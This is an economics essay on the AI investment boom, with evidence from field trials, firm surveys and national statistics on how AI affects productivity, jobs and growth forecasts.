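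An overnight ban on data centres might well cause a recession, but hardly anyone in government proposes that. A gradual slowdown would give other activity time to take over. Electricians, for example, could move to factories and housing. Yglesias (2026) complains in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people forget this when they simply subtract data-centre construction from GDP. Oxford Economics expects that a slower build-out would also ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates, which would help home builders.

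AI investment will stop adding to growth at some point even without new rules. Spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so if the hyperscalers spent $730 billion every year, the 0.4–0.8 percentage points that AI investment has been adding would disappear. A policy that makes this happen two years earlier is responsible only for the growth lost in those two years.

Slowing down earlier might even make the eventual fall smaller. MacCarthy and Klaus give the example of an industry that plans 1,000 data centres when customers will pay for only 100. Local opposition would save it from building some of the other 900. The market analyst Ed Yardeni, who expects the boom to continue, also thinks limits on money, power and political support are healthy for it, because they make companies choose their projects more carefully. This argument assumes that companies would otherwise build too many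 data centres; if demand keeps up with construction, a slowdown prevents useful investment.

How a slowdown is carried out matters as much as its size. Suppose a venture has borrowed $20 billion to build a data centre, and its tenant will start paying when the building opens. If a ban stops construction halfway, the venture has to pay interest without receiving rent, and its lenders may lose most of their money. If the ban applies only to new permits, the venture can finish the building and repay the loan. Governments that want to slow AI can therefore avoid much of the financial risk by announcing rules early and letting current projects finish.

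Defenders of the boom are right that a recession can do harm long after it ends. People who leave school or university during a recession earn less for many years, and some workers who lose their jobs never find equally good ones. American output never returned to its earlier trend after 2008. A recession that left GDP permanently 1 percent lower would cost about $330 billion a year. Within four years, the total loss would exceed everything the hyperscalers spent in 2025 and 2026. A mild recession like that of 2001 would probably cost much less, which is another reason the debt matters.

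A podcast interviewer told Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data-centre construction, that stopping it all tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before they put so much money into a technology that their own leaders say could be very dangerous (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). This is a fair answer to investors who ask for protection because they have already invested. If governments accepted that argument, any industry could escape regulation by borrowing enough. But the reply does not address the harm to construction workers and new graduates, who took no part in the decision and would suffer most from a recession.

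The future output lost to a slowdown could be by far the largest of the three costs, and the size of the investment is a poor guide to it. If AI investment is a bubble because customers will never pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres, slowing down probably sacrifices little future output. But if AI is going to make the country much richer, a delay could be very expensive, even if many of today's investors lose their money. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much more people and firms produce when they use AI.

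## What AI does for workers and firms

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends four of them writing reports. An AI assistant cuts the time for the reports by 30 percent, which frees 1.2 hours, or 3 percent of the week. If the analyst fills that time with equally useful work, output rises by about 3 percent. In general:

largest gain in output ≈ share of working hours the task takes × share of that time AI saves

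In this case that is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. Even an AI that wrote the reports instantly would free only four hours, raising output by 11 percent (40 ÷ 36). The formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out anything a firm could not have made or would not have attempted without AI.

Firms usually get less than this maximum. The analyst has to check the AI's draft, which takes perhaps 20 minutes, and a colleague spends another 12 minutes correcting an invented figure that the analyst missed. That leaves 40 of the 72 minutes saved, or 1.7 percent of the working week. If the analyst spends them on longer breaks or on polishing slides, the firm has nothing more to sell. And if a manager who is already behind must approve every report, faster writing only adds to the backlog.

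### Trials with early tools

In the best-known study of AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that gradually introduced a chat assistant before ChatGPT existed. With the assistant suggesting replies, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices resolved 34 percent more, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which reviews this research. Novices probably gained most because the assistant passed on the habits of better agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which agents also replied faster with AI, but there were signs that it can disrupt the work of the best agents.

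Productivity gains on individual tasks carry over to the firm more fully in customer support than in most office jobs. Answering customers is nearly the whole job, and one agent often handles a problem from start to finish, so a 15 percent gain on the task is close to a 15 percent gain for the department.

Programming has had more trials than any other occupation. When researchers asked developers to build a small web server, those with an early version of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes lines of code, were 56 percent more productive. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three later field experiments in which 4,867 developers did their normal work and the gain was smaller, at 26 percent.

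### Experienced developers who got slower

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that sceptics cite most, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones could be done with AI, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

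The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the slowdown it found is out of date. But the developers also believed that AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average, which is still a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saves.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers used newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task on their own. Ten developers from the original trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits finished them 4 percent faster, but both margins of error include no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, probably also because pay had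 been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the time for the other six, it saves two hours in ten, or 20 percent. But if the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only half an hour in seven, or 7 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to give them up for an experiment.

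### Agents in 2026

The most informative study of newer agents comes from Microsoft, which offered Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to its engineers in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have passed review and become part of a product. They predicted what early adopters would have produced without the agents, based on the output of engineers who never tried them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than predicted, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 34 percent. These engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the increase is in addition to any gain from those tools.

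Microsoft did not assign the agents at random. Engineers who adopted them early may have been the ones expecting a busy spring, in which case the estimated effect would include that extra work. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect, which makes this explanation less likely. They also compared each engineer's weeks and found that engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more. The second figure is probably too high, because people use a coding tool most when they have the most code to write. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

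*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which four experienced engineers at AKE Technologies worked on real robot-programming tasks with and without an AI agent that ran on the premises. They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent lacked spatial understanding of the robot's movements and helped only with very repetitive code. The trial covered only four people and one agent, so it is weak evidence about AI in general, but it suggests that results from ordinary software may not carry over to specialised work.

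The engineers' results also improved over the two days of the trial, from 2 of 10 solutions meeting the company's programming standards on the first day to 5 of 8 on the second, after the researchers had redesigned the agent and the engineers had practised. A short trial can thus miss gains that come with experience. It can also overstate gains if early enthusiasm later wears off. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of an earlier coding tool, Cursor, in which the gain had vanished by the third month. At Microsoft the gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Four months is too short to show whether the extra code will be expensive to maintain.

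### Writing code and shipping it

Merged code still has to be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool up to autonomous agents saved 180 percent more changes to their code and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more finished versions of their software.

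Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 means not easily. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, the relation is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

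where all three quantities start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by 26 percent and then stops. More reviewers would raise this limit, and so would an AI that people trusted to review code by itself.

The last step is finding users. New apps have appeared faster in several of the big app marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not risen, and a growing share of them attract hardly anyone. The study is observational, and it omits software that companies write for themselves, where programmers know that somebody asked for the product. Still, programming is the occupation where AI is most advanced, and a 180 percent gain in writing code there has not been matched by any gain in total use of new apps.

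### What workers and executives report

People who use AI heavily report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. The difference arises partly because people take on tasks that AI does quickly but that matter little, such as building an attractive dashboard for a research project.

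Even the lower figures are probably too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the 40-point error in the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

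Executives give a very different picture. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Three central banks and an Australian university ran the surveys. In the United States and Britain, staff recruited the executives by telephone and did not pay them, which keeps out impostors, a common problem in paid online surveys.

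| Firms, percent | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use some form of AI | 78 | 71 | 65 | 59 | 69 |
| No effect on productivity in past three years | 91 | 89 | 91 | 79 | 89 |
| No effect on employment in past three years | 89 | 89 | 95 | 81 | over 90 |
| Average productivity gain expected in next three years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Nine in ten firms report that AI has had no effect on their sales per employee, although more than two-thirds use it. The average gain over three years was 0.29 percent. Much of the explanation is that a firm can count as using AI even if it does very little with it. Making pictures with AI or running a robot is enough. Most of the results also give large employers more weight. A US Census Bureau survey, which asked different questions, found that only 18 percent of businesses were using AI in December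 2025.

The hours are also short. The executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, and American employees reported 1.8. If AI cut the time for those tasks by 30 percent, the employees' 1.8 hours of work would otherwise have taken about 2.6, and the saving is 0.8 hours, or 2 percent of a 40-hour week. That is the most such a firm could gain, before any checking or idle time. (Agents loosen this limit, because they can work for hours while their user does something else.)

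The executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from lower employment. American employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent.

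The forecast of 1.4 percent is imprecise because executives chose between broad categories, and the researchers counted every gain below 5 percent as 2.5 percent and every gain above it as 7.5 percent. Sixty percent of firms expected no change, and the 12 percent that expected a large gain account for more than half of the average. If those firms each gained 20 percent, the average would be nearly 3 percent. The executives' earlier sales forecasts were somewhat accurate. Firms that expected faster sales growth than others did grow faster a year later, though by only about half the difference they had predicted, but none of the executives had forecast the effects of a technology that changes this quickly.

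Executives can see better than individual workers whether extra effort leads to extra sales, but they are less able to tell what caused a small change. A rise of 2 percent over three years could also come from a new product or a weaker competitor. Many executives who answered "no effect" probably meant that they hadn't noticed one. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, but AI is also a topic that appeals to investors.

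### Payroll records and company accounts

Official data on pay and hours avoid the problem of faulty impressions. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked such data to surveys about chatbot use. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that users saved 3 percent of their time on average, with no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. The newer version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), still finds no effect, although most employers in the affected occupations now have chatbot initiatives. According to the University of Chicago's summary, the study rules out changes above 2 percent after two years, even among intensive users and at workplaces that had invested heavily.

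These results are strong evidence that chatbots had not yet displaced many Danish workers or raised their earnings, but weaker evidence about productivity. If an accountant on a fixed salary finishes her work 3 percent sooner but still stays until five o'clock, her pay and hours do not change, whether she spends the spare time on more accounts or on a break.

Hiring may react sooner than pay. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot from January 2023. Early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot went on sale, so simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would be misleading. The study instead used the dates on which each firm's existing GitHub contract came up for review. Firms had fixed these dates before Copilot existed, but a review made it easier to buy, so some firms got easier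 access sooner, somewhat as if at random.

Among firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29 percent after a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The firms did not lay off more people, and with 8,000 employees on average their technical headcount barely moved. The study covers Copilot up to mid-2025 and does not measure output. Firms may have hired less because their programmers were getting more done, or because managers expected that they soon would. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

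Company accounts come closest to measuring what firms gain from AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, matched a survey on technology use with the accounts of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Well-run firms tend both to adopt AI and to be productive, so the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, which the European firm's managers cannot influence. They estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent. This could be too high if the kinds of firm that adopt AI in America also benefit from other new technology, both there and in Europe.

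If the 69 percent of firms that use AI had each gained 4 percent, the average gain across all firms would be 2.8 percent, nearly ten times what the executives report. The executives probably overlook some real gains, but many of their firms use AI for only an hour or two a week, and a 4 percent gain is hard to reach with so little use. The average gain up to the end of 2025 was therefore probably above 0.3 percent and well below 2.8 percent. Neither study covers the months when Microsoft's engineers started using agents, or the stronger models that companies have released since.

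## What national statistics show about productivity and jobs

The studies of firms estimate an average gain from AI of 0.3 to 2.8 percent over three years. Spread evenly, that would add 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year to national productivity growth. American productivity growth fell by 0.8 points between 2024 and 2025, so an effect at the top of this range might just be noticeable in the national figures, but one at the bottom would not.

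### Output and hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main measure of output per hour covers only business, which excludes the parts of GDP produced by government, non-profit organisations, households and farms. AI that makes a state school teacher more productive therefore doesn't raise it. Data on hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, with adjustments for paid leave, unpaid overtime and self-employment. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent, so productivity grew at 3.6 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth, so the productivity figure will probably be revised up.

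Productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single quarter to show a trend. Productivity grew at a rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then at 1.6 and 0.8 percent in the next two. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, it rose by 2.1 percent. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, which has made output per hour about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Some people credit this faster growth to AI.

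Measured productivity growth depends partly on how statisticians count hours. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in six quarters of 2024 and 2025 without changing output. Largely as a result, average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, a bigger change than the smallest plausible effect of AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* warns that the hours count could also be biased if the benchmark data exclude unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If their output appears in GDP but their hours are missing, productivity looks higher than it is.

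Britain has had the opposite problem. Its household survey recorded more hours than payroll records did, which made productivity growth look too low, and the statistics office switched to a new method in November. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that, on the new method, output per hour rose by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is slightly more than in the United States, although Britain has had no data-centre boom on the American scale. But the annual rate was 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6 percent in the fourth, and British productivity has grown by only about 1.2 percent a year since 2019.

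### More servers or better methods

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides the 2.2 percent growth in output per hour in 2025 among capital, skills and total factor productivity (TFP). Capital per hour grew by 2.3 percent, which added 0.9 percentage points because capital accounts for roughly two-fifths of business income. Changes in the age and education of the workforce added 0.4 points, and TFP added 0.8. The contributions do not sum exactly to 2.2 because of rounding.

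| US business, growth in percent a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital and skills (the difference) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The data-centre boom could raise output per hour by about a quarter of a percent a year through extra capital alone. Furman calculates that investment in data centres and their equipment is above its old trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. To earn the 12 percent return assumed earlier, every $100 invested has to bring in about $20.50 a year after running costs. If the new centres earn that much, one year of extra building raises output by about 0.27 percent (1.3 × 0.205). Output per hour rises by nearly as much, because the centres employ few people. About 60 percent of the income only replaces servers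 and buildings as they wear out, so the country gets richer by less than the full increase in output.

If the centres stood empty instead, statisticians would still count the servers as capital. Output would not rise, and measured TFP would fall.

The AI boom was barely visible in the capital figures by the end of 2025. Total capital grew by 2.7 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. Information processing equipment contributed 0.5 percentage points of capital growth in 2022 and 0.3 in 2024, the last year with detailed data. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, argues that capital spending, including on AI, drove productivity growth in 2025 more than efficiency did. Capital was the largest of the three parts of productivity growth that year, but it contributed less than the 1.1 points it had added in 2024, so the figures show no acceleration in its contribution that could be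 attributed to AI.

The 2025 figures could be revised substantially. For the latest year, the agency groups assets into six broad types instead of the usual 90. This probably understates how much a surge in servers adds to capital growth, because a dollar of servers has to earn more each year than a dollar of office building. If later data show faster capital growth, the estimate of TFP growth will fall from 0.8 percent, which is slightly below the average of 0.9 percent since 1987.

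### Did AI cause the pickup?

In a November 2026 paper, Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find only small effects from AI so far. They attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, code and images. They finished most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter or the more capable models released since. But annual productivity growth has hardly changed since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated it at 2.2 percent for the year to the second quarter, and a quarter later it was 2.1 percent.

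The timing also supports them. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the faster period began. Output per hour grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and TFP growth almost halved, even as more firms adopted AI. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026), who heads the St. Louis Fed, thinks much of the rise in productivity comes from firms that responded to rapidly rising costs after the pandemic by investing in many kinds of automation, of which AI is only one.

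Some central bankers have been more willing to credit AI. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, Goolsbee (2026) recalls arguing in a speech a year and a half earlier that the faster growth looked related to technology and AI and might last several years, while others attributed it to one-off changes such as working from home. The faster growth has lasted. But few firms used AI for much at the time of that first speech, so any contribution from technology was probably mostly from technology other than AI.

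The best evidence for an early effect comes from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications, and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector's productivity was already growing unusually fast, by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so about 6 points of the increase remain to be explained.

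The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but the blog's starting values put its output per worker in early 2024 at about four times the national average. The sector therefore accounts for around 7 percent of output (somewhat less at current prices), and 6 extra points of growth there add 0.4 points to national growth. If AI caused all of that, it would explain a good part of the difference between the economy's 2.2 percent growth and its average of 1.2 percent since 2010.

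This sector also includes data centres, so workers' use of AI probably did not cause all of its growth in output per worker. A company that rents out servers needs few extra staff when it installs more of them, so its output per worker rises sharply. The sector's output may also include some AI developers' sales. Those sales are real output, but they aren't evidence that the customers became more productive.

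If AI had made its customers more productive, productivity growth should have sped up in other industries that use it heavily. Soto and colleagues grouped American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services) has faster productivity growth than construction or hotels. But trends in all the groups have been fairly steady for years, without the widening gap that AI should produce.

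Even a large productivity gain in one industry can have little effect on the national figures. Suppose programmers become twice as productive and the price of software halves, but customers buy only a little more of it. Spending on software falls, some programmers move to jobs such as nursing or teaching, where productivity grows slowly, and later advances in programming apply to a smaller part of the economy. Musalem cites this shift, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, as one reason large gains at firms can produce only small gains nationally.

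Staff at the St. Louis Fed estimated a 25 percent probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Their model assumes that the economy alternates between periods of fast and slow productivity growth, and uses recent data to estimate which one it is in. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, also find no strong evidence of a high-growth period. They note that the figures looked similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge, which economists recognised only once it was well under way.

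### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth stayed low for about another decade. The usual explanation today is the productivity J-curve, in which a major new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise, then raises it.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI, tidy up data and train the others. Their work has lasting value, but the statistics record most of it as a running cost. The last column of the table includes their work as ten units of investment a year.

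| Year | People in production | Output per person in production | Measured output | Output including the new systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.12 | 112 | 112 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, then rises by 5 percent in the second and 18.5 percent in the third. With the new systems included, productivity growth in those years is zero, 4.5 percent and 7 percent. The official figure understates growth at the start and overstates it at the end, when the firm is earning a return on unrecorded investment.

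The same arithmetic limits how much growth the J-curve can hide. If a country puts 1 percent of GDP into unrecorded reorganisation every year, measured growth is a point lower in the first year and unaffected after that, because only an increase in the hidden investment lowers growth. Hiding a gain of one point a year for five years would require that investment to reach 5 percent of GDP. In the United States that is about $1.65 trillion a year, more than twice the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers. The J-curve could easily be hiding a few tenths of a point of growth today, but not a years-long boom.

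The J-curve theory is still hard to refute, because it predicts weak figures before the gains arrive, and weak figures are also what one would expect if AI achieved little. The historical examples do not help much, because economists chose electricity and computers for their eventual success and left out technologies whose gains never came. American productivity has not dipped, either, so anyone who applies the theory to AI now has to argue that growth would have been well above 2 percent if firms had not been reorganising.

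In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects the gains to take five to eight years to appear, which would be between 2027 and 2030 if counted from ChatGPT's release. Messer founded an AI company and has an interest in the answer, but also cites a 2025 Census Bureau working paper that found a J-curve among early industrial users of AI. The forecast can be checked against national figures in those years, but comparing firms is a better test, because those that reorganised early should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not.

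### What GDP leaves out

GDP values most things at the price people pay, so it largely leaves out free services. Messer points to the millions of people who can now ask a chatbot questions that once required a doctor, lawyer or tutor. When someone who could never have afforded a lawyer gets useful free advice, that person is better off but GDP stays the same. If someone else cancels a $200 appointment because the chatbot answered their question, GDP falls by $200 until they spend the money on something else.

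Price changes cause another error, especially in services, where statisticians often have to estimate output from revenue. An accountancy firm that prepares 1,000 tax returns at $1,000 each has revenue of $1 million. If AI lets it prepare 2,000 at $500 each, its revenue is still $1 million. Measured output doubles if the price index reflects the lower price, but otherwise stays the same. Improvements in quality at the same price are also missed if the index doesn't account for them.

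Soto and colleagues note that statisticians may also record AI's gains under the wrong heading, crediting capital for an effect that belongs to TFP, or the reverse. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, find that American executives perceive larger gains than can be measured, and that these gains come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. Price indexes handle product improvements worst, which could explain the gap, but executives may also be too optimistic.

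Statisticians were already missing much of the benefit of free search engines and online maps, so measurement error can explain why AI's effect on growth looks small only if the error has grown. GDP also counts some spending that isn't a gain. If criminals use AI to commit more fraud and households pay for extra protection, the payments raise GDP even though the households are no safer.

### Jobs

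American unemployment is moderate by historical standards, and Soto and colleagues see signs of a build-out, not of job losses across the economy. Carollo and colleagues describe the labour market effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some impact on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later.

Layoffs are the most visible sign of AI's effect on jobs, but probably the least informative. A company that blames AI for job cuts may be telling the truth, or it may prefer that explanation to admitting that sales are poor. The layoffs blamed on AI are also few compared with the normal turnover of a large economy. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, about the same as in August. If AI had caused 16,000 of those job losses, it would have accounted for 1 percent of the total.

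AI is more likely to reduce hiring than to cause layoffs. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence of this among younger workers, and Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. A firm doesn't have to announce that it has stopped replacing the juniors it promotes. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, so a fall of 1 percent would mean 54,000 fewer hires a month. That is too few to stand out in the monthly figures, but it comes to about 650,000 in a year, and most of the loss would fall on people looking for their first job. The harm to them could also last longer than the figures show, because beginners learn by doing the simple tasks that AI takes over.

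The unemployment rate can also miss this, because it counts only people who are looking for work. A graduate who gives up and goes back to university is no longer counted, so Soto and colleagues also track the share of young people in the labour force. Analysts can also look at the wrong industry. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, but most people in programming-intensive occupations work in professional and technical services, not in the information sector.

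Young people also do badly whenever hiring is slow, with or without AI. Barr (2026) reports in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation in the United States was close to zero over 2025, but so was growth in the labour force, and unemployment stayed near its normal level. To separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market, researchers have to compare young people in occupations exposed to AI with young people in other occupations. The Danish payroll study, which found no effect, has some of the best data, but a fall in hiring would take time to show up in the earnings and hours it measured.

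Over the past year, hourly compensation rose by 1.0 percent after inflation, about half as much as output per hour. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0 percent of business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. A data-centre boom would lower this share, because the income from servers goes to their owners. But the share was falling long before anyone built data centres for AI, and the figures do not separate the effect of the boom from that of older causes.

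## Forecasts of growth from AI

AI has had only a small measurable effect on national productivity so far, so economists cannot forecast its future effect by extending a trend. Most instead base their forecasts on estimates of how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will save on that work. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which forecasts of the extra annual growth in labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. Other economists model what would happen if AI also did the work of researchers, and in some of these models growth accelerates without limit.

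### One formula, two answers

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8 percent. At the current size of the American economy, that is the difference between about $220 billion and $2.3 trillion a year. The formula is:

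gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If an activity makes up 5 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources. To estimate the two terms, economists split each of them in two:

gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

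MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast. He counted 20 percent of tasks, by value, as exposed to AI and assumed that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks. In his forecast, AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the tasks' total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent. The productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent.

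The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time, and each row keeps the changes above it.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 1.99% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.42% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.84% |

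The first two changes alone multiply the estimate by 6.5. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study of how much language models could cut the time particular tasks take. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. The second test is looser, because AI may have an ability a job requires and still be unable to do the job any faster.

Both estimates base the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that American firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of suitable tasks at current costs. Acemoglu in effect keeps that share fixed for ten years, whereas Aghion and Bunel assume the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. To estimate the labour saving, Acemoglu averages the results of a study of customer support and an experiment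 on writing. Aghion and Bunel add the early Copilot experiment, which Acemoglu leaves out because its programming task was too narrow.

The formula is accurate only for small savings. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour costs 29 percent less per task, while a tool that saves 40 percent of the time raises output per hour by 67 percent. Both estimates treat savings per task and gains in output per hour as the same measure, though the difference between them is small at 5 percent and considerable at 40 percent.

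Aghion and Bunel based a second estimate on earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom around 2000. If AI had similar effects, it would add 8 to 14 percent to productivity over ten years, after which the extra growth would end. But electricity and computers are two of the most successful technologies in history, so choosing them for comparison largely assumes that AI will have a large effect.

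Later estimates with similar methods still differ. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, analyze 65 American industries and estimate a productivity gain of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

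### Which inputs are out of date

Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and it may already affect about that share. In the survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, American employees reported using AI for 1.8 hours a week around the start of 2026, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough, because time spent using AI is not always useful work. But there is little reason to think that use will stop growing now.

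The 23 percent looks especially dated. A firm that wants a camera to inspect its bread has to pay for a system that does only that, while one chatbot subscription covers hundreds of tasks. The 20 percent is probably too low as well, since it comes from a 2023 study of language models, done before agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

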